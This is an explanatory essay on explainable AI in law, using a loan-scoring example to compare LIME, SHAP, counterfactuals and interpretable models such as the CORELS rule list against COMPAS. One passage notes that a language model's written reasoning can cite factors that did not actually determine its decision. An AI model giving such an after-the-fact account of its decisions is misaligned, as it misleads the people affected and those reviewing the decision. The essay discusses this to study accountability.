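# Explainable AI and legal accountability: what explanations can establish when objectives are unclear or inputs may be wrong

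## What counts as explaining a decision, and as being held to account for it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of computer science that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how an automated system reached a particular output. Lawyers became interested in it once banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies began using machines to score and sort people. The law already requires many human decision-makers to give reasons, so it was natural to ask for reasons when software decides. People who work on this question disagree about whether the explanations engineers can supply help to hold anyone to account.

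The idea dates from the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. They made it display its reasons on request because they doubted that doctors would follow advice they could not check. The law professor Gillian Hadfield points out in *Explanation and justification* that this was fairly easy because people had written every rule in the program. Explaining a recommendation meant finding the rule and showing it. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from data to pursue a goal that a programmer sets, and often nobody can read the result.

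In 2017 a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists recommended explanation for problems "where the objectives are not clear and inputs might be erroneous" (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, *Accountability of AI Under the Law*). Critics reply that explanation is weakest in exactly those cases.

### A refused loan

A lender scores each applicant with this formula, where income is in thousands a year:

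score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 20 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 36, and her file shows one missed payment. She starts with 40 points, gains 18 for her income and loses 20 for the missed payment. Her score is 38, so the lender refuses her.

Either of two changes would have got her the loan. With an income of 60 she would have scored exactly 50, and with no missed payment she would have scored 58.

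Anyone with a pencil can work all this out, because the formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," wrote Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. That doesn't help when nobody can follow the model, and even a small model can be too complex to follow. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from just three facts about each student.

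### Explanation, transparency and justification

Here, an explanation is a description a person can understand of how particular inputs led a system to a particular output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that it should let an observer work out how much a given input influenced the output. They say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. The refused applicant could ask what the main factors were (the missed payment, then her income). She could ask whether changing one of them would have changed the decision (yes, a clean record would have). Or she could ask why the lender approved her neighbour, who earns the same, and learn that the neighbour has never missed a payment.

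None of this requires transparency, which means opening the system itself to inspection, for instance by publishing its code. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) notes that an organisation can be transparent by releasing information as it stands, whether or not anyone can understand it, while explaining usually also requires making that information intelligible. Publishing the lender's formula would come close to explaining its decision, but the applicant could have all 941 weights and still not know why she failed. A decision can also be explained without transparency. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare the system to a human decision-maker, from whom the law wants an account of which factors counted, not a record of signals passing between neurons. Someone could find out whether race affected a loan decision by changing only the race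 in the application and running it again, without looking inside the model.

Justification, by contrast, means showing that the decision was right. Hadfield gives the example of a loan officer who refuses an application while inside a brain scanner. The scan might establish that a certain brain region was instrumental in the refusal, which would be a true causal statement but not a reason. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a reason, and market rules accept it. The applicant's race could also be the reason, but the law forbids refusing people on that basis. A lender that decides by drawing random numbers breaches its implied duty to consider an application on its merits. In Hadfield's view, the people affected by a decision mostly want to know which of these explains it, and care about the mechanics only as far as they help answer that question.

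Writers disagree about how explanation and justification are related. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), treats them as independent, since a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows a legal usage in which explanation is one part of justification, and "reason-giving" covers both. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026), Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues say a justification gives reasons that aim to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. This differs slightly from showing that the decision is good, since people sometimes accept bad decisions and reject good ones. All of these writers would agree that telling the refused applicant "Your missed payment lowered your score by 20 points" explains her score but leaves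 open whether a missed payment should lower it by that much, or at all.

### Answering to somebody

Later writers on AI have drawn on *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European government. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. Bovens chose the milder word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are still good at getting redress.

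In the loan example, the actor is the lender, not the formula, and the forum might be a court or a financial ombudsman. If the lender posted the formula on its website, the lender would be transparent but not yet accountable in Bovens's sense, because no particular body would have to examine the formula. *LAAF* (2026), which adapts the definition to applications built on language models, divides the relation into five parts: an actor, a forum, standards to judge by, a process for calling the actor to explain, and implications. If any of these is absent, the relation fails. A complainant therefore needs more than a perfect explanation of the model to hold the lender to account.

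The law puts explanations to work in three main ways, and an explanation that serves one can be useless for another.

Review is the examination of a decision by a person or body able to change it. Reasons give the reviewer something to check. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe how uneven the duty to give reasons is in American law. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can spot and challenge an error, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. An agency must publicly explain a new policy, but a court reviewing a single decision under that policy will usually presume the decision correct and ask only that it not be arbitrary. Some decisions hardly need reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on generative AI in public administration, gives the example of a driver whom a camera films going through a red light, where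 a plain description of what happened is enough to support the ticket.

Liability determines who must pay for harm, and an explanation can serve as a defence. In most American discrimination cases, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the claimant must first produce some evidence of intentional bias, and the defendant must then offer a competing explanation. In a few settings, such as employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender are enough to shift the burden of explanation to the defendant. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay because it caused the injury, whatever its reasons.

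Contestation means that the affected person claims the decision was wrong and asks for its reversal. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision, while accepting that the original one was correct. An applicant who finds a better-paid job and reapplies with an income of 60 is taking recourse, while one who writes to the lender to say that she never missed a payment is contesting the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) observes that explainable AI researchers have focused mostly on recourse and given comparatively little attention to contestation, which is at least as important in law. European data protection law, for example, grants a right to contest certain automated decisions. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which helps people understand a system, from contestability,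 which gives them a way to challenge and appeal its decisions.

Wachter and colleagues hoped that a single kind of explanation could serve most of these purposes. They list three aims for the person affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better one, which is called recourse. The loan example will show that a sentence that works well for recourse can be of little use for contesting the decision.

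### Four ways to produce an explanation

When nobody can read the model, a separate method has to produce the explanation afterwards, without altering the model. Such a post-hoc explanation raises the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose measuring faithfulness by treating the explanation as a second, simpler predictor, giving it the applicant's details and slight variations on them, and counting how often its answers agree with the model's. If the explanation names low income as the decisive factor, raising the income should change the model's answer.

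LIME is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each input a number for its influence on the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) acknowledges that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so LIME aims to be faithful only near one case. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs each through the model, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, balancing how closely the formula matches the model's outputs near this applicant against how simple the formula is. For the lender's model, LIME should recover the weights 0.5 and −20, because that model is already linear. For a curved model, the weights describe only cases close to this applicant's, and someone else would get different ones. Such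 a local explanation can still reveal a flaw in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples, and found that it relied on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either belief. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group.

SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, is also a feature attribution method, but it divides up a total. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Begin with the average prediction over all applicants, as if one knew nothing about this one. Reveal her features one at a time and note how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what came before it, so SHAP averages each feature's steps over every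 possible order. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 50 and 0.2 missed payments, which makes the average score 61, and suppose that income and missed payments are unrelated. Revealing this applicant's income of 36 lowers the expected score to 54, and revealing her missed payment lowers it to 38. With a linear model the order makes no difference, and each contribution is simply the weight times the gap between her value and the average. (Lundberg and Lee's printed formula for linear models takes the constant term as the starting point, here 40. That cannot be right, since 40 − 7 − 16 is 17. The starting point has to be the average prediction, which is how they define it elsewhere in the paper.)

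Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output. An absent feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the contribution assigned to that feature must not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves open what the model is taken to predict when a feature is missing. Somebody must decide that first, and different choices can give different answers. For the refused applicant, counting a missing feature as zero gives the division from the original arithmetic, while counting it as average gives the one SHAP gave above.

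| | Missing feature counts as zero | Missing feature counts as average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 61 |
| Income of 36 | +18 | −7 |
| One missed payment | −20 | −16 |
| Score | 38 | 38 |

Both columns add up, although her income helped her in one and hurt her in the other. A lender that reports either column without saying which comparison it used tells her less than it seems to.

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing anything up. It states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, and Wachter and colleagues find that change by a search. The model stays fixed while a program looks for an altered record x′ that solves

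min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual record, f is the model, y′ is the score she needed, and d measures the distance between her record and the altered one. The program looks for the record most like hers that would have got that score. The squared term penalizes missing the target score, and d penalizes differences from her actual record. λ sets the weight of the first penalty, and the program keeps raising it until the altered record scores close enough to the target.

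Choosing d takes most of the judgement, because d determines whether 24 thousand more in income counts as a bigger change than one missed payment fewer. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical person lies from the middle of the group. They offer this as a first choice to refine for each task, and the lender would have to refine it, because if more than half of all applicants have no missed payments, the median absolute deviation is zero and the division is impossible. The search can also return meaningless values. If it varied only the missed payments, with no other constraint, its answer would be 0.4 of a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with the law students, when their program proposed races of 0.3 and −0.4 on a scale where only 0 and 1 meant anything. They fixed it by holding the variable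 at each permitted value in turn and keeping the closest solution. Even then, the formula aims at a score of exactly 50, so with missed payments held at zero it would cut the applicant's income to 20 to reach that score. A sensible lender would penalise only scores below 50, which gives the same answer as the pencil arithmetic, no missed payment and a score of 58.

Large language models have added a fourth kind of explanation, written reasoning. A lender that used such a model to assess applications could also ask it to set out its steps, and would get a fluent paragraph, much like a loan officer's file note, about a modest income and a blemished payment record. But the model generates that paragraph in the same way as it generates the decision, and the factors it cites may not be the ones that determined the result. Reasoning written before the answer may well shape it, because that text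 becomes part of the model's input, but reasoning written afterwards can only be a reconstruction. Human explanations are a poor standard of comparison, because people are, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues remark, "notoriously inaccurate" when they account for their decisions after the fact.

### A wrong fact and an unsettled goal

In the formula example, faithfulness is not in doubt, but the missed payment could belong to another person with the same name. That would be an input error, which is a false, outdated or misattributed fact about the person in the data given to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues list this mix-up among the ordinary errors in lenders' data, along with outdated employment details and duplicate entries in a credit history. With the correct facts, the applicant would score 58 and should have received her loan.

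Every explanation she might receive is still faithful to the model, which did subtract 20 points for a missed payment. If the lender tells her about the subtraction, she may recognise that the debt is not hers and contest the refusal. If it tells her instead that an income of 60 would have been enough, she may spend years trying to raise her income when the refusal rested on a mistake. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual can point to correct data when other data could have been amended in the person's favour, and they recommend giving several. Someone still has to notice that the recorded fact is false, because the error cannot be detected from the arithmetic.

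In another version of the case, the applicant did miss the payment, so her file is accurate, but the lender never settled what the score is for. Some of its managers want loans repaid, others want profit, and the board has promised the public fair access to credit. The lender's objective is incompletely specified, meaning that nobody has fully stated it, or perhaps could state it, in a form that can be used to train or test the system. These goals can lead to different scoring rules. A manager who cares about profit might find that customers who miss one payment bring in late fees, and set the deduction for a missed payment at 5 points. The applicant would then score 53 and get her loan. A manager who cares about access might want to stop counting low incomes against applicants.

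The explanation of the 38 is the same whichever manager is right, which makes it hard to say what would count as an error. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct when it matches the fact that the decision-maker cares about, such as whether the applicant would actually repay. This lender has not decided which fact it cares about, so the applicant can learn precisely how the formula treated her but has no standard for judging that treatment.

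Finally, suppose an ombudsman has to decide whether the refusal should stand when the file may contain a stranger's debt and the lender cannot say what it was trying to achieve. Is an account of how 36 and 1 became 38 the best thing she can ask for, because it gives her somewhere to start? Or should she insist on a model she can read for herself, reasons and evidence from the lender, or tests and liability rules that work without any explanation?

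## The view that explanation suits decisions whose goals cannot be fully written down

The Harvard working group (Doshi-Velez and colleagues) would advise the ombudsman to ask for the explanation. They think it is worth having because the goal is unsettled and the file may be wrong, which are also the reasons her case is hard. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist and one of the group's two lead authors, had worked out the technical part of this argument earlier in 2017, and the group then added the legal part.

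### Incomplete is not the same as uncertain

Engineers train a system to do well on a measure they choose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that people also want a system to be safe or fair, and often cannot express these goals as numbers. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. People then fall back on explanation, because if they can see the reasoning behind an output, they can check it against standards they could not encode.

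Doshi-Velez and Kim call this difficulty incompleteness in the formalisation of a problem, and they distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for that. Similarly, a lender might put an applicant's chance of default at 12%, give or take 3 points, and collect more repayment records to narrow the range. If the lender also wants to give fair access to credit, but nobody has found a way to train the model for that, more repayment records will only improve its predictions of repayment. The margin of error will not show how far the model falls short on fair access, because the lender calculates that margin against repayment alone.

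Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five such situations. A scientist who wants knowledge from a model cannot say beforehand what that knowledge will look like. A safety engineer cannot test a complex system in every circumstance in which it might fail. A lender may have a notion of fairness too abstract to program, or may have protected some groups but missed a bias that nobody thought of. A hospital may have two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, that conflict in ways it has to settle case by case. And a system may optimise a stand-in for the real goal. Their example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but takes no account of whether patients will stick to the treatment. A doctor who saw that a recommendation depended only on the expected drop in cholesterol might notice the omission, even though nobody had told her to look for it.

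They consider explanations unnecessary for systems whose mistakes matter little and for systems that people have studied and tested enough to trust. Their examples are advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They also observe that once researchers had defined some notions of fairness and privacy mathematically, work on those notions flourished without any need for interpretability. On this account, explanation is for whatever people have not formalised, so they need it less as they formalise more.

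The argument assumes that people can often recognise a bad reason more easily than they can write down all the good ones, though Doshi-Velez and Kim leave this mostly implicit. A loan manager who could not define fair lending would still object if they learned that the model deducted points for foreign-sounding names. If people could not do this, explanations would be useless for goals that nobody can state. Whether they can do it reliably is an empirical question. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that the field judges interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They want researchers instead to give real users a real task, test whether explanations help them find more errors or discriminate less, and compare the results with those from explanations written by people. Their own paper does not include such an experiment.

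### When people already have to explain themselves

Doshi-Velez and colleagues asked when society already expects a person to explain a decision, and found three conditions. One is that the decision must affect somebody else. An investor who loses a client's money may well owe the client an explanation, but she owes nobody one if the money was her own. Another is that knowing the decision was wrong must be useful. A casino has no reason to ask a winning gambler how she chose her number, since it cannot get the money back and the same bet will not work twice.

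Finally, there must be some reason to suspect a mistake. The reason may be an input to the decision, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon, or the result, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. It may also be the decision-maker's position. Company directors can enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain their decisions even when nothing looks wrong.

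These conditions can be met to different degrees. Weaker evidence of wrongdoing justifies a demand for reasons when the injury is serious and a court could remedy it, and strong evidence justifies a demand even when the harm is fairly small. The conditions also match the order of many American lawsuits, in which the claimant first shows that the defendant caused her an injury the court can remedy, then produces some evidence of wrongdoing. The defendant has to offer an innocent explanation only after that.

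Requiring grounds for suspicion is a problem for the refused applicant, because if her file contains someone else's debt, she may have no reason to suspect anything until somebody tells her that a missed payment counted against her. The point about directors could cover her if a lender making thousands of important decisions faces similar temptations, but the group's own example is about company boards.

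American law requires people to give reasons in some cases but not others, and the purposes behind its rules help explain why. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective designs because they have the money and expertise to inspect and test products, and their customers presumably do not. The court does not need to know how the designers made their choice, whereas a discrimination case usually depends on the employer's reasons.

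Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, partly because answering to the public might push them towards popular verdicts, and partly because challenges to their reasoning would overload the courts and weaken confidence in trials. A judge must explain a sentence but can usually rule on a request for a hearing with almost no explanation, and an agency may not have to explain some national security decisions at all. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute some of this variation to historical accident.

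They found much less variation in what people want to know once they are entitled to ask. Their questions are the three that the refused applicant could put to the lender. A list of the main factors lets a court check that a custody ruling took account of the child's interests, or that a prosecution took no account of race. Asking whether a different fact would have changed the decision helps when the decision-maker may use that fact for some purposes but not others, as American colleges could with an applicant's race in 2017. Comparing two similar cases tests consistency. A bank may treat income as decisive, but it should not do so for one applicant and largely ignore income for a similar one.

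The group concluded that, for now, AI systems should be held to the same legal standard of explanation as people. A company then could not escape a duty to give reasons by handing the decision to a machine, and it would not have to pay for explanations that nobody would demand from a human. The two standards may diverge later. For instance, jurors are excused from giving reasons partly because public opinion could put pressure on them, and this concern does not apply to a program.

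### A second system to do the explaining

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think engineers can usually meet this standard without opening up the model. They treat the explanation as the product of a separate system, whose predictions a tester can compare with the model's. If f is the model, x is a person's record and e is the rule that the explanation system produces for it, the rule is faithful if

e(x′) = f(x′) for every record x′ close to x

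An explanation system might produce the rule "approve anyone with no missed payments and refuse everyone else" for the refused applicant, who has an income of 36 and one missed payment. To test the rule, the lender varies her record a little. With one missed payment and any income from 30 to 42, the formula gives scores from 35 to 41 and refuses her. With no missed payments and the same range of incomes, it gives scores from 55 to 61 and approves her. The rule gives the same decisions as the formula in all these cases, so it is faithful for her.

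The rule fails for someone with an income of 15 and no missed payments, whom it would approve but the formula refuses with a score of 47.5. The group would not count that against the rule, because they expect an explanation to hold only for related cases. For example, an explanation of what happened to a frail, elderly patient need not apply to a young cancer patient. But someone has to decide which cases are close enough. If the test for the refused applicant included incomes up to 60, the rule would fail, because at 60 the formula would approve her despite the missed payment.

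A regulator could require the two systems to agree at a certain rate. It could also require explanations only in some contexts, leaving the model free to use more complicated logic in the few cases that need it. Independent firms could specialise in building explanation systems. Trade secrets become less of an obstacle because the tester never has to see the model's code. If the test shows that race improperly affected a loan decision, the group considers that a sufficient legal explanation. The company itself can find out whether bad data or a bad algorithm caused the problem.

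The group assumes that small changes to a record will not change the output drastically, because engineers try to train models not to behave that way. Engineers do not always succeed, and researchers can often change an image classifier's answer with alterations too small for a person to see. A rule about missed payments also passes the test even if the debt belongs to someone else.

### Proofs, statistics and explanations compared

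Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two other tools. A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system will behave in a certain way, like the proofs behind encryption. Statistical evidence measures performance over many cases, for example whether an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. The table below paraphrases theirs, except for the last cell, which is quoted.

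| Tool | Where it works well | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | People can fully formalise both the problem and the solution | Nobody can formalise the problem well enough, which is most cases |
| Statistical evidence | People can fully formalise the outcomes, and either take a strict liability view or can wait for some harm to happen and measure it | Nobody can fully formalise the objective in advance |
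| Explanation | The problem is incompletely specified, its objectives are unclear and its inputs may be wrong | "Situations in which other forms of accountability are not possible" |

The group gives only brief reasons for the explanation row, but the loan example helps fill them in. A mathematician could prove that the lender's software computes the formula correctly, or that another missed payment never raises a score. She could not prove that the formula gives fair access to credit until somebody had defined fair access. An auditor who counts outcomes must also know which outcomes to count. The group accepts that some discrimination shows up only in outcome figures, such as a lender approving more men than women with similar finances, but somebody must first think to compare men with women. The ombudsman needs no such definition before she uses an explanation. She reads that a missed payment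 lowered the score by 20 points and judges whether that was reasonable, by standards she may never have written down.

Proofs and statistics are also less useful when the inputs may be wrong. A proof about the software holds whatever is in the file, so it cannot show that the file is right. If one file in fifty contains somebody else's debt, the lender's overall figures may look excellent while it turns away people who should have had loans. More generally, Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that statistics cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. An explanation names the facts behind one decision, so a person who knows that one of those facts is false can challenge it.

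This argument rules out the alternatives more convincingly than it shows that explanation works. It is also more convincing for some bad inputs than for others. The group's examples of suspect inputs are an irrelevant fact (the moon), a forbidden one (race) and a missing one (a credit report that the lender never checked). Anyone who reads a list of the factors can spot these, but a false entry under a legitimate heading, like the stranger's debt, is harder to catch.

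The table's last cell is odd because it lists situations where "other forms of accountability are not possible" as a poor fit for explanation. According to the same table, proofs and statistics both do badly when the objective cannot be formalised. If other forms of accountability are not possible in those cases, then explanation works badly on the same problems for which the neighbouring cell recommends it. The surrounding text also suggests the opposite of the last cell, since it describes hard-to-formalise problems for which explanation "might be the only available tool". Doshi-Velez and colleagues have posted several copies of the paper with different abstracts, and the cell is worded the same in each.

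The cell probably contains a stray "not". Without it, the cell means that explanation is a poor choice where a proof or good statistics would do, which fits the group's concern about cost. The phrase may instead belong in the middle column, where it would describe another situation that calls for explanation. The cell could also mean that explanation should never be the only safeguard. Many critics would agree with that, but it is hard to reconcile with the remark about the only available tool.

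### What the working group concedes

An explanation system can use only the terms it has been prepared to use. A court may need an explanation in terms of gender or diabetes, but a camera supplies pixels, and a clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables. Engineers can train a system to translate these inputs into the court's terms if they have enough labelled examples. It can still be difficult to test how changing one factor would affect a decision. For example, testing whether a security system that scans faces treats women differently requires a second face that matches the first in everything except gender.

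Explanation is harder in lawsuits because the parties often learn which factors matter only after the event. If the data never recorded age, for example, nobody can search it for stand-ins for age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to remedies that courts already use when evidence is missing. A court can draw inferences against the party that could have supplied the information, or make that party pay for unreasonable record-keeping. The parties might also agree on a substitute measure or another kind of test.

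Anyone who wants to question a decision later also needs a record of its inputs, intermediate steps and output from that day. A doctor sued by a patient can usually say afterwards why she made a diagnosis, but a program keeps no record unless its designers build it to, and deleting data saves storage and protects privacy. Wachter and colleagues add that the lender must either compute its explanations when it makes the decision or archive a copy of the model. Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of explanation costs, including the creation and storage of decision logs, and argue that explanations are socially useful only when the total benefits exceed the total costs.

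A lending program's decisions can still depend on race when race is left out of the data, because the program can infer sensitive facts from other information, much as it can infer age and gender from shopping habits. The lender cannot detect this unless it knows its applicants' race. The group therefore wants the law to let companies collect sensitive facts but use them only to check the system.

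The last concession is that explanation can make decisions worse. A duty to explain may rule out an accurate model that nobody can summarise, and an official may pass over the best option for one that is easier to defend. If a system made fewer errors without explanations, Doshi-Velez and colleagues would consider just monitoring it to check that the errors were not concentrated on protected groups or on the same person. They see no point in requiring a toaster to explain why the bread is ready. For loans, they think society may be willing to accept a slightly less accurate model in return for being able to verify that it does not discriminate. They admit they have little data on what any of this would cost.

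### The legal case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues began from a gap in European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people contest certain automated decisions but, in their reading, gave them no right to learn the reasons for a particular decision. It mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. They read the binding articles as entitling people only to a general overview of how a system worked. The EU's Court of Justice has since read the right of access more generously, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

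Wachter and colleagues argued that a counterfactual gives a borrower enough to act on without revealing how the model works. Their example is a letter stating that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have approved her at £45,000. She learns that her income mattered, and if she expects a pay rise, she can judge whether to reapply. The lender might have changed its model by then, so they suggest that it could promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. If she already earns £45,000, she has grounds to contest the refusal.

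That last use is the best argument for explanation where inputs might be wrong. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues note that an organisation need not tell them which records most influenced a decision. If the organisation holds a great deal of data, a person might have to check tens of thousands of items, which a counterfactual narrows to a few. How much this helps depends on what happens after the person objects, which the GDPR leaves unclear. The correction could decide the case if the system runs again on the corrected data, but explaining the old decision makes no practical difference if an official reconsiders the case from scratch and ignores the system.

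Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to give counterfactuals to anyone who asked, whatever the outcome and whether or not a human had taken part in the decision. A refused applicant could then ask for one without first suspecting an error. They also thought that a limited number of counterfactuals was unlikely to reveal trade secrets or other people's data. But they did not think counterfactuals were enough for every purpose. One person's counterfactual provides no statistical evidence of racial bias, and it may be insufficient where people need to understand how the system works. It can also mislead as advice, because a higher income may come with a change of career that also affects the score.

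### The argument since 2025

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes the strongest recent claim for this view. It argues that nobody can fully establish alignment, roughly whether a system pursues the goals people intended, without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. Standard evaluations can detect failures but cannot identify their causes. This claim goes further than Doshi-Velez and Kim, who called explanations one of several ways to make the gaps in a formalisation visible. It also shares a weakness with the 2017 table, because even if tests cannot settle what a model is optimising for, it does not follow that explanations can.

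Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) point out in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that a doctor using an AI recommendation may need to know whether accepting or rejecting it would protect her from a lawsuit or help her argue for her patient. A list of the factors behind the recommendation would not tell her that. They want designers to consider such legal uses from the start, which suggests that the working group's three questions may not be enough in every setting.

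*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a way to check explanations against the law automatically. The system encodes the legal rules for eligibility and uses a solver, a program that looks for contradictions, to test whether the explanation and the outcome are together consistent with those rules. To create cases the system should reject, the researchers kept the explanation and reversed the decision, so that the stated reason no longer supported the result. This is a useful check on an agency that gives the wrong reason. But someone must first write down and encode the rules, so the method is closer to the proofs in the working group's table than to the explanations.

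Legislators have accepted part of the argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a legal overview, cites the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of the decision. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027. Both laws tie the duty to how much the decision matters to the person. This is closer to the working group's first condition, an effect on somebody else, than to its table, because neither law makes the duty depend on whether the goal was clear or the data doubtful.

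Some philosophers object that a right to explanation holds machines to a higher standard than human institutions, or that ordinary people cannot interpret the explanations they receive. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) defend, with reservations, counterfactual explanations, which they think partly avoid both objections. Counterfactuals take little computation and work with any model, and psychological research suggests that children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past might have gone differently.

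Huang and Grote are much less hopeful that a single counterfactual chosen by the lender's software will help anyone find a mistake in the data. They would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The refused applicant could remove the missed payment from her record, resubmit it and see the refusal change to an approval. Freiesleben and colleagues also call for a right to submit altered inputs and see whether the decision changes, but they do so because they think explanations alone do not satisfy the right to contest.

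## The view that the model itself should be readable

The working group assumed that the lender would keep its unreadable model and add a second system to explain it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected that assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use interpretable models for decisions that can seriously harm people, so that nobody needs a separate explanation.

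### Explanations that must be wrong somewhere

If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be a readable version of the model, and the lender could use it instead. If the lender still needs the original, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. For example, the one-line rule about missed payments gave the same result as the lender's formula for the refused applicant, but not for someone with an income of 15. An explanation system that agrees with its model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the people affected don't know whether theirs is one of them.

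An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model made them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record, without using race. Race is correlated with both in the American data she has worked with, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule that mentions race. A defendant would then be told, wrongly, that the model predicted his arrest because he is black. Rudin would call such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

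The argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but a narrower statement, such as "We would have approved you with no missed payments," can be true even though it leaves out most of the formula. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for other reasons, because the smallest change that would reverse the decision differs from person to person, and because a counterfactual doesn't help a decision-maker weigh facts that are not in the file.

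### COMPAS and a four-line rule list

Her main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The score runs from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counts as medium or high risk. Its owner, Northpointe, now called equivant, has kept the formula secret. A defendant challenged that secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

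Rudin belonged to the team that tested a readable alternative. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the records of 6,907 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would face a new charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, searches through lists of if-then rules for the one with the lowest value of

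share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

They set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule has to cut the error by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. The program can also prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower value. It produced this list:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
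3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The team ran ten rounds, each time holding back a tenth of the people for testing, and got slightly different lists from round to round. On average, the lists were correct for 66.5% of the people held back, and COMPAS was correct for 66.0%. This difference is too small to favor either, because results varied by nearly two points between rounds. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been correct about 54% of the time.

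Rudin contrasts the three facts in the list with the "130+ factors" in COMPAS, a number the company disputes. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* replies to a 2018 study that had matched COMPAS with just two inputs. It says that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a person's needs. It also objects that the study probably developed and tested its short scale on the same data. Angelino and colleagues did test on people held out of training, but those people came from the same county.

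A bigger limitation is that Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or merely secret, and COMPAS may be only secret. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), by Rudin, Wang and Coker, responds to the company's claim that COMPAS is logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, on a few transformed variables. If that claim is true, the tie between COMPAS and a simple model shows that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy, but it doesn't show that simple models can match complicated ones.

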